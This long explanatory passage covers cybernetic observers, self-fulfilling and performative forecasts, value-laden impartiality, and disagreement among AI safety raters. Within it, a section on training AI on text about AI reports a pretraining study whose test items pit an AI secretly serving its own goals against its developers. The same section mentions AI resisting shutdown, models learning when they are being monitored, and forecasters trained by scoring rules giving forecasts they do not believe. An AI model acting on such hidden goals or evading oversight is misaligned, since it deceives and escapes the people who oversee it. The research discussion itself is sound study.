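She may be able to predict the machine anyway. Von Foerster points out that if someone enters a positive number in a calculator and keeps pressing the square-root key, the display approaches 1. Starting from 256, it shows 16, 4, 2, then about 1.41. Repeated fourth roots also approach 1. Someone who sees only that the display has settled at 1 can predict the next value but can't tell which operation produces it.

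### An observer without a purpose?

Mick Ashby, who looks after Ross Ashby's digital archive, argues in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* that von Foerster's distinction did cybernetics some harm. He objects that the "observer" is an abstraction with no purpose except observing, while real observers want something. An auditor checks that a company obeys the law, and a modeller wants to know how something works. A butcher and a neurologist both need a model of a pig's brain, but the neurologist's has to be far more detailed. He also complains that the vague definition invited rival ones, and that since 1974 much of the field has turned into philosophy of little practical use.

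Von Foerster had an answer to the complaint about purpose. In 1979 he cited the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who defined a first-order observer as one who states the system's purpose and a second-order observer as one who states his own purpose. Under Pask's second definition, the engineer has to say whether she wants a warm room or a low bill. Mick Ashby's objection therefore works against the phrase "observing systems" but not against Pask's definition.

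The lack of results is harder to excuse. Bessel predicted how far two astronomers' timings would differ, which anyone could check. Von Foerster's lectures on second-order cybernetics contain no comparable prediction. He gave the 1991 lecture to family therapists, and a defender could say that second-order cybernetics is a way of working, in which a therapist asks how her own questions affect a family's quarrel. That may well be useful, but someone would have to compare families whose therapists do and don't work this way to find out.

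More recent work at least gives the observer a precise role. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts with an observer who decides which states count as good, such as a room between 19°C and 25°C. An agent is a good regulator if there is some starting state from which it and its environment always stay in good states. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as its sensors receive new information. These beliefs may be trivial. A heater that always runs at the same low power might "believe" only that the room is in the good range.

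The observer chooses the goal and the interpretation, but the system's behaviour determines which interpretations are consistent. So a description can depend on someone's purpose and still be wrong. This result is mathematical, not experimental, and builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on treating things as if they had beliefs and goals. It shows that an idea like von Foerster's can be made exact, but not that his school produced testable findings.

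Mick Ashby prefers to classify regulators by their models. A simple regulator has a model of the system it controls. A reflexive one also has a model of itself, so a robot, for example, can detect that one arm has stopped working and use the other. An ethical one adds a model of acceptable behaviour. This classification makes purposes clearer, but he justifies the need for a model by citing the good regulator theorem as stated in the title of its paper, which is a stronger claim than Conant and Ross Ashby proved.

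### Evaluating generative AI

In her University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) applies these ideas to AI systems that generate text. She starts with a thermostat. Someone can ask whether the room is at the set temperature, why that temperature was chosen, or who decides what counts as comfortable. For a language model trained on human feedback, the corresponding questions are whether training brings the model closer to its objective, who rated the answers and under what instructions, and whose moral standards and commercial interests shaped that objective.

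Johnson assigns the last of these questions to third-order cybernetics. Von Foerster said in 1991 that a third order would add nothing new, because an observer who reflects on her own observing has already entered the circle of self-reference. They disagree mostly about labels. But an evaluator who has examined her own assumptions may still overlook those of the company that commissioned the test, and she can look for them by asking Johnson's question.

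The thesis is most useful where Johnson turns these questions into methods. During a year at Google, she developed a benchmark from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals. In 2022 she found that PaLM, a Google language model, answered differently when she asked how unimportant, rather than how important, religion was in its life, although people treat the two questions as equivalent. She therefore wrote about a dozen wordings of each question and averaged the results. She also corrected for the model's bias towards particular answer options.

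She then compared the model's probabilities for each answer with the share of people in each country who gave it. Comparing only the most likely answers would hide disagreement within a country. If 60% of a country's people call religion important and 40% don't, a model that always answers "important" agrees with the majority but represents the country badly. The model was closest to Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from the Netherlands, on whether respondents would object to having homosexuals as neighbours.

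The observer supplies the wording of a test's questions, and Johnson measures and reduces its effect, much as the astronomers did with their delays. Averaging can't remove the effect of anything all twelve wordings share. If they are all in English, for example, another evaluator can translate them and see whether the result changes. She can't run a similar check on the statement that everyone is inside the loop. Johnson also proposes that benchmark designers record who labelled the data, what it covers, how they defined the rewards and why they think the test measures what it should, which would let critics object to particular decisions.

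Johnson also makes a stronger claim, that a model's answers don't exist inside it beforehand and that the prompt helps create them. She compares this to measurement in quantum physics. The comparison could mislead, because a fixed model with fixed settings has a definite probability of giving each answer to each wording before anyone prompts it. PaLM's sensitivity shows that no single wording reveals "the model's view" of religion, but how the model responds to each wording can still be a matter of fact. Two evaluators who use the same model, settings and wordings should find the same probabilities.

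She argues more convincingly that tests shape what models become. A developer who reads the result about neighbours may retrain the model, and the published result will then describe a model that people no longer use.

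## Can a forecast be right if publishing it changes the outcome?

Publishing a forecast can make it out of date, just as publishing test results can. Philosophers call a prediction reflexive if publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. That change can make the prediction true or false.

### Acting on a prediction

The best-known example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. Enough of them believe the rumour and queue for their money that the bank fails within two days, because no bank can pay everybody at once.

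Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Whoever made the false claim can then cite the outcome as proof. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction leads people to act in ways that make it false. For example, if a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers may fill it.

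His main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists in America kept black workers out of their unions because, they said, black workers broke strikes. But after the First World War, many unemployed black workers who could not join a union took the work that employers offered during strikes. In industries where unions later admitted them, black strikebreaking almost disappeared. So we can sometimes test whether a prophecy fulfilled itself by looking at places where people stopped acting on it.

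The American economist Robert Lucas found a related problem in the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. Some of these models implied that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting higher inflation. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argues that such simulations give no useful information about the effects of a new policy, because the numbers in the models depend on what people expect, and a new policy changes their expectations. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. Suppose families save most of a tax rebate because they know it won't be repeated. A model fitted to their behaviour will predict that they would also save most of a permanent rebate, but they would spend it. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but denied that this was evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

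The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower form of feedback, in which experts classify people, the people learn what the experts believe about their category and change, and the experts then revise the category. Philosophers call such categories looping kinds. One of Hacking's examples was multiple personality disorder. When American psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often, around 1970, a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was seventeen, and psychiatrists came to expect this. Hacking argued that people, unlike quarks, can respond to how experts classify them, but he didn't conclude that the patients were pretending.

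### A forecast that stays true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish a reliable economic forecast, because people would react to it. If the forecast were corrected for their reaction, they would react to the corrected version too, and it would need another correction, as in MacKay's later argument about Ann.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can sometimes be right even though people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of the proof in *Performative Prediction*. If the outcome stays within fixed limits and people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast will come true after publication.

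Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home if they think she will lose. If a newspaper publishes the forecast p, her share of the vote will be

0.48 + 0.3 × (p − 0.5)

A forecast of 50% leaves her share at 48%, and every point below 50% costs her 0.3 points. The newspaper's pollster has measured the 48% correctly. But if he publishes it, she gets 0.48 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.474, or 47.4%. If he publishes 47.4% instead, she gets 47.2%. To find a forecast that comes true, he sets the result equal to the forecast:

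p = 0.48 + 0.3 × (p − 0.5)

This gives 0.7p = 0.33, so p is about 0.4714. If he publishes 47.14%, she gets 47.14%.

The general proof doesn't need a formula for the reaction. If the pollster publishes 0%, the candidate can't get less than that, and if he publishes 100%, she can't get more. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. Unless the result jumps, at least one forecast must equal the result it produces.

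In this example, the pollster could also reach 47.14% by repeatedly correcting his forecast, since each correction leaves three tenths of the previous error. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on corrections that converge like this. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. Suppose voters rally to the underdog instead, so that near 50%, lowering the forecast by one point adds 1.2 points to her share. Publishing 48% then gives 50.4%, publishing 50.4% gives 47.5%, and publishing 47.5% gives 51%. Each correction makes the error larger, but a forecast of 49.1% would still come true.

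But continuity matters. Suppose the candidate's party sends out volunteers only if the forecast is below 50%, and that she gets 51% of the vote with their help and 49% without it. Every forecast is then wrong, like the prediction machine's answers about the lamp.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. If the pollster tosses a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50%, his forecasts average 49.95% and the results average 50%. He can make the difference between these averages as small as he likes by moving the two forecasts closer together. But each forecast is still wrong, and anyone who looks only at the elections for which he published 49.9% will find that he was more than a point too low every time.

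### What the forecaster has to know

The 1954 theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster still has to find it. He needs to know what would happen without a forecast and how voters will react to one. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that he therefore also needs to know how far voters will believe him. If only half as many voters as he expects take notice, the 0.3 in the formula becomes 0.15, and his forecast of 47.14% produces a result of 47.57%.

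With Perdomo's method, the forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction in advance, because he learns it from many rounds of forecasts and results. He needs roughly four times as many rounds to halve his error. A school that makes predictions about thousands of pupils might collect enough results, but a pollster can't, because each election happens only once.

A statistically correct public forecast may also not exist. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that this can happen in markets where people are uncertain about the future, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

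A forecast that comes true can still do harm by changing who wins. Publishing the forecast of 47.14% lowers the candidate's share of the vote by almost a point. If her strongest rival has 47.5% and minor candidates share the rest, she loses, but she would have won without the forecast.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. If depositors believe whatever a respected banker says, she will be right whether she says the bank will survive or fail. Palacio-Vera calls people like these depositors "trackers", because they do what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. Among trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can't stay impartial just by telling the truth, because her choice of forecast determines the outcome.

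### Models that change their own data

Companies now use machine learning to make predictions about individual people on a large scale. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a customer likely to default on a loan charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

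Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining their model. But customers respond to the new model too, so developers have to retrain it again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produced would give the same model. The forecast of 47.14% is performatively stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

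ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when developers change the model. The loss is the score for the model's errors. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how much its slope changes when the data change. Each retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value.

For a forecast of a single number with squared-error loss, γ equals β, so ε only has to be less than 1. The voters who desert a losing candidate meet this condition, with an ε of 0.3. Those who rally to the underdog have an ε of 1.2, which is why the pollster's corrections made the forecast worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later methods, describes one remedy, penalising large changes between successive versions of a model.

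A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, even if accuracy is all that matters. This example, with invented numbers, is based on one about biased coins by Perdomo and colleagues. A bank lends to two groups of equal size. If it predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everybody, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. Because the bank gives better terms to people it trusts, raising its prediction for a group by one percentage point raises that group's repayment rate by 0.2 points, and lowering the prediction has the opposite effect.

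| Model | Prediction for each group | Share that repays | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Most accurate | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The second model exaggerates, and its predictions don't come true. Its error is still smaller, because the exaggeration pushes the two groups further apart and makes each borrower easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

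Proper scoring rules reward accurate forecasts in a way that makes a forecaster who can't affect the outcome do best by reporting what she believes. The Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* concludes that the rules lose this property when forecasts affect outcomes. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to give forecasts it doesn't expect to come true.

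Perdomo gives an extreme case, in which the chance of an event is one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who keeps saying "about 50%" is right on average, but his squared error of about 0.25 is the largest possible. If he says 0%, the event happens 1% of the time, and if he says 100%, it happens 99% of the time. In both cases his squared error is only 0.01. If the event is a pupil dropping out of school, a forecast that keeps nearly everyone in school is as accurate by this measure as one that drives nearly everyone out.

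People rarely follow forecasts so closely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when people react weakly, the stable model is close to the most accurate one. They also ran simulations using real credit records, but they had to assume how applicants would respond to the model, so the strength of real reactions still has to be measured.

### Training AI on text about AI

Predictions about AI can influence AI systems even if nobody believes them. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, news and research papers about machines that lie or refuse to shut down. If a developer then tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may behave as those texts would lead a reader to expect.

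Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test of this idea. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in the text about AI that they learned from:

- The baseline model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
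- For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI, and put other web text in its place. This affected about 9% of the main collection.
- For the third model, they added invented documents about AI systems that misbehave. These came to about 1% of the training text.
- For the fourth, they added a similar amount of text about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high.

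Other language models wrote the invented documents in the form of news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. The researchers had generated documents about similar situations for 2,671 questions, but not for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

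| Model | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The figure dropped from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents and from 40% to 6% on questions without them. The second drop suggests that the model had probably learned something more general than which answers the documents favoured. This isn't a very demanding test, because Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

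The evidence that text about bad behaviour does damage is weaker. The third model did about as badly as random guessing, which would score 50%, and the extra text made no difference on the other questions. The filtered model is better evidence, because it chose the misaligned action much less often than the baseline.

Further training after pre-training might have removed these differences, so Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same examples of good answers, including some about safety. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with extra text about aligned AI 9% of the time. The model with extra text about misaligned AI did better than the baseline, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may find it easier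 to train bad behaviour out of a model that has already learned to represent it. But text about misaligned AI had a lasting bad effect in some versions of the experiment that added it only near the end of pre-training.

Adding the text about aligned AI only in the last tenth of that training gave most of the benefit. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

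The models were far smaller than the largest commercial ones. The researchers trained each kind only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. A choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task with real tools. The later training was simpler than what leading companies use and left out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The extra text also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely.

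### Researchers whose papers become training data

A researcher who writes about misbehaving AI can affect the systems she studies if developers train on her papers. Her own influence is probably tiny. The invented documents in the main stage of training came to 5 billion tokens, about as much text as 385,000 papers of 13,000 tokens each. But many other people also write about AI, and a developer may train on all of their work.

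These results don't give her a reason to stop publishing. Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI, and many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. So a researcher who reports a failure might do some good by also describing what a well-behaved system would have done. But Tice and colleagues see a case for filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because such material could help a model tell when someone is watching.

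She also has to be careful about what she counts as confirmation. Suppose she predicts that AI systems will resist shutdown, and later models trained on her paper and thousands like it do resist. She may have been right about AI, or she and her colleagues may have helped to cause the behaviour. She can investigate by testing models whose developers collected their training text before anyone made the prediction. A better test is to train otherwise identical models with and without the text, as Tice and colleagues did. Merton similarly compared unions that excluded black workers with unions that admitted them.

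But she can't learn from these comparisons how the AI in the good examples should behave. In the question about the successor, Tice and colleagues count following the developers' official goals as the aligned choice. Someone who thought those goals were bad would want the AI in the documents to choose differently.

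## Can anyone judge values from an impartial standpoint?

People who disagree about which goals an AI should follow might look for an impartial judge. Philosophers have imagined several, each lacking something that makes real people unfair, but it has proved much easier to remove a judge's stake in the outcome than her values.

### Four imaginary judges

Suppose a town has to put a rubbish tip on one of two sites. Ruth, a councillor, lives next to one of them and wants to judge fairly.

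In 1759 Adam Smith advised people in Ruth's position to imagine an impartial spectator, who understands everyone's situation and sympathises with them but has no connection to any of them. This removes her preference for herself and her friends. Smith thought people needed this help because a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake all night, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had destroyed China. The spectator still has ordinary human feelings, so Ruth has to ask what he would feel about the smell and the lorries.

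In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick's judge takes "the point of view of the Universe", from which one person's good matters no more than another's. The judge gives no extra weight to people who are close in place or time. Ruth would have to count every household equally, including families who won't move in for another thirty years.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer, proposed in 1952, knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how each option would feel to everybody. He has no personal interests or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. This standard requires more than impartiality, and no real person could meet it. Firth used the observer to explain what "right" means, not to give people a method for making judgments. The philosopher Richard Brandt asked whether two such observers who had grown up in different societies would always react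 alike. If they wouldn't, Firth's description doesn't determine what is right.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based impartiality more on ignorance than on kindness. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, sex, talents, religion or plans. Rawls didn't intend the veil for local planning, but the idea can be applied there. A resident who didn't know which house was hers could look after her own interests and still be fair.

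### One veil, two verdicts

The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar device in the 1950s, and he and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from it. Suppose a society has three equal-sized groups and must choose between two policies. The numbers measure how well off each group would be.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
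| Y | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Harsanyi's chooser doesn't know which group she will belong to, so she gives herself a one-in-three chance of each. She can expect 8 from X and 6 from Y, and she takes X. Rawls's chooser compares the worst that could happen to her. That is 2 under X and 5 under Y, so she takes Y. This rule is called maximin, because it maximises the minimum. (Rawls applied it to rights, income and opportunities rather than to welfare, but the arithmetic is the same.)

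Neither chooser knows who she is, so neither can favour herself. They still disagree about how much a bad outcome for one group should count against good outcomes for the others.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago, which she can reach only by plane. Maximin would require her to stay, however small the risk of a crash, because a crash would be worse than anything that could happen in New York.

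Rawls accepted that maximin is a poor rule for everyday gambles. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished this rule from the principle that society should do its best for the worst-off, calling them "two very different things", and set out to defend the principle without relying on the rule. One of his reasons was that people must be able to keep their agreement once the veil of ignorance lifts. A member of group 1 who gets 2 so that others can have 10 and 12 may not feel bound by a calculation about averages.

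Rawls also hides the odds, so the two choosers arguably aren't behind quite the same veil. Somebody has to decide how much to hide, and Moehler (2018) argues that this is a moral decision. Rawls refuses to assume equal odds because he wants to protect the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't simply cancel another's loss. Harsanyi assumes equal odds because he takes morality to be about the interests of society as a whole.

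Hiding the odds wouldn't settle the matter anyway. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities. One is Harsanyi's approach of treating all the possibilities as equally likely, and another is maximin. A third, from the statistician Leonard Savage, minimises the chooser's greatest possible regret. Someone who picks X could miss out on at most 3 points, in group 1, compared with 5 for Y, in group 3, so this rule favours X. The fourth, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results. It favours X if the best result gets more than three eighths of the weight, and Y if it gets less.

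### Reasons that belong to one person

Another objection is that an impartial judge leaves out some good reasons. Nagel distinguishes agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone, from agent-relative reasons, which refer to the person who has them. Anyone has a reason to want Ruth's bad headache to stop. But if she badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, she has a reason to practise, while other people have little reason to care whether she does.

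Both kinds of reason are objective in Nagel's sense, since an outsider can understand both. But the outsider can recognise the pianist's reason without sharing it. Whether anyone can play all the Beethoven sonatas by heart hardly matters in the view from nowhere. An extreme utilitarian might conclude that Ruth has no reason to learn them and should get rid of the wish. Nagel accepts that this view is consistent but sees nothing to support it except a desire to eliminate perspective from ethics.

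Nagel finds it harder to explain rules about what a person may do to others. After a crash on a lonely road, a driver could get his badly injured friends to hospital if he twisted a child's arm until her grandmother handed over the car keys. A sore arm is a much smaller evil than leaving his friends without treatment, yet most people feel a special reason not to hurt the child. Nagel admits that such reasons are puzzling, because it isn't obvious why the driver should have a stronger reason not to twist the child's arm himself than to stop somebody else from twisting it.

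Bernard Williams, who defended an absolute conception of the physical world, thought nobody could live by its counterpart in ethics. In a well-known example, he imagines George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If George turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. From the point of view of the universe, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as one more preference to add to the total, and so separates him from the commitments that make his life his own.

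Defenders of impartiality reply that it is a standard for judging rules, habits and motives, and that people needn't apply it to every decision. Children probably do better when parents love their own children most, so an impartial judge would approve of that partiality. This argument works well for parents but less well for George, because an impartial judge might still wish that he had weaker convictions. Williams also doubted that people could keep deep attachments while believing that only their usefulness justified them.

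His objection has less force against someone who holds an official role. A referee agrees to set aside her love for her daughter only for the ninety minutes of a match. Nagel similarly suggests that institutions such as the state could take on much of the impartial work so that individuals can get on with their own lives.

### When one group's view seems neutral

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young thought the ideal of impartiality could do harm. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that nobody can set aside their history and feelings when they judge, and that members of a dominant group easily mistake their own experience for everyone's.

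Suppose a firm promotes people who are available until eight in the evening. The rule is the same for men and women, but it suits employees who have someone at home to look after their children. An employee who complains appears to be asking for special treatment, while the managers appear neutral.

Defenders answer that the managers weren't impartial enough. People who didn't know whether they would have children to collect from school would be unlikely to agree to this rule. If so, Young's example supports the ideal, because it shows someone failing to meet it. That seems right, but her practical point still holds. The managers could sincerely imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance and still not think of the school run. They would learn about the problem sooner by asking the employees, and Young wanted groups affected by a decision to be able to speak for themselves.

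### How much evidence is enough?

Sticking to the facts may not keep an overseer out of these disputes. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments if their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, patients may die of side effects if she wrongly declares a drug safe, or for lack of the drug if she wrongly declares it unsafe. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

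Suppose two overseers, Ines and Tom, have to decide whether to block the release of an AI model that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is. Ines thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. If a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost of release is 9p and the expected cost of blocking is 1 − p. These are equal when

9p = 1 − p

which gives p = 0.1, so Ines blocks the model if the probability is above 10%. Tom thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. His equation is p = 1 − p, and he blocks it only above 50%.

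After testing, both put the probability at 20%. For Ines, the expected loss is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 from releasing the model and 0.8 from blocking it, so she blocks it. For Tom, the expected loss is 0.2 from releasing it and 0.8 from blocking it, so he releases it. They disagree about what to do even though they agree on every fact about the model.

More testing might end the dispute without changing either person's values, because those values lead to different decisions only when the probability is between 10% and 50%. If it fell to 3%, both would release the model, and if it rose to 70%, both would block it.

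Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. Ines and Tom would write "20%" in their report, and a minister would choose the threshold. Isaac Levi suggested in 1960 that a profession could set common standards of proof, such as the 5% significance level in statistics. Its members then wouldn't have to weigh the consequences each time, but the profession would make a value judgement in choosing the standards.

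Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the claim that the probability is 20%, and she could be wrong about that too. Heather Douglas made the objection more concrete in 2000 by examining experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed about whether some tissue samples were cancerous, and someone had to classify them before anyone could calculate a risk. Researchers also had to choose how to estimate the effects of low doses from those of high ones. A cautious choice protects the public but may impose unnecessary rules on industry.

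The same thing could happen to a tester who reads 100 transcripts of a model's conversations. In ten the model clearly deceives the user, and in another ten it is hard to tell. She can report a deception rate of 10% or 20%, depending on which mistake she would rather risk, but she can also report both figures and publish the transcripts. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works to the extent that testers can separate their doubtful decisions for others to review, which would be hard to do for every small decision in a long investigation.

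### Who rates the answers?

The people who rate a language model's answers make thousands of decisions like the tester's, and developers often know little about these raters. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records for collections of safety ratings that gave the raters' countries and details such as age and gender. They found eight, and in one of these, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural region.

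Raters often disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to questions related to gender. About three people scored each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Their scores differed in 85.3% of cases, although this overstates the conflict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. Some differences were systematic. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

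Members of the same group didn't agree much either. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women therefore hasn't captured a single male view or a single female view, because neither exists.

People within the same country disagree about values too. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They showed participants everyday requests to a chatbot, with four possible answers. The answers differed in whether they reflected religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed personal freedom or economic and physical security. In every country,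 substantial numbers of people preferred each combination. The 21 language models they tested were much more alike. In English, the models leaned almost entirely towards secular values and personal freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Saakyan and colleagues measured what developers miss if they leave out part of the world. They sorted countries into four groups using the same two dimensions of values, and looked for items that most raters in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. About 10% of items in most of the collections qualified. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from countries with traditional values and an emphasis on personal freedom found it harmful, while none of the eight from secular countries with the same emphasis did.

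The figure fell to about 3% when Saakyan and colleagues demanded stronger evidence of a difference. They had also counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe to miss as few dangers as possible, which is a decision about inductive risk. Cultural region predicted ratings in six of the eight collections, even after they allowed for age, gender and, where they had it, ethnicity, but it explained on average less than 5% of the variation between raters.

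In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once about a subject of their choice. Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, perhaps because ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to behave badly.

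Not every disagreement between raters reflects different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two other causes. Raters may misunderstand the task and need better training, or the instructions may be vague and need rewriting. If a policy forbids "offensive language", for instance, raters can't tell whether a history lesson may quote a slur. But whoever clarifies the policy has to decide what to allow, so a dispute about wording can turn into a dispute about values.

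Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions without a settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who wants to respect minority opinions therefore first has to find out which minority ratings reflect an actual opinion.

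### What an average leaves out

To train a model, developers usually reduce several people's ratings of an answer to one number or label. If half the raters score an answer 0 out of 100 for harm and half score it 100, it averages 50, the same as an answer that everyone scores 50. The average doesn't show that raters disagreed about the first answer.

Whether this matters depends on why the developer asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

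- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Disagreement is just error, and the designers can overrule anyone.
- **Evidence:** raters help the designers find something out. If it is a fact, such as whether an answer is true, a majority vote makes sense because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If it is what the public thinks, the spread of opinion is part of the finding.
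- **Authority:** raters decide on behalf of the population, somewhat as a jury or a small parliament would. They have to be a representative sample, and the designers have a reason to follow their decision even if they think it is wrong.

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each quality they assess. For example, a company could treat experts' ratings as evidence about medical accuracy, and give a representative panel authority over how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

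A representative panel still needs a rule for combining its ratings, and the raters can't settle which rule to use by rating more answers. Choosing a rule brings back the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. Suppose three equally large groups give one answer average scores of 2, 10 and 12 out of 12, and another answer 5, 6 and 7. A developer who trains on the overall average will teach the model to prefer the first answer, while one who doesn't want to serve any group badly will choose the second.

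Majority voting can also do what Young feared. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, majority voting typically turns a Western, white and male perspective into the "truth" that a model learns. But a split vote alone doesn't show that this has happened. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of social media posts with three raters each, concedes that when two raters outvote a third, the third may have misread the post.

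Ali and colleagues found that training models on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. The result is encouraging for people who want to keep disagreement in the data, but the full set had about three ratings per answer rather than one majority label, so the models may have benefited partly from having more examples.
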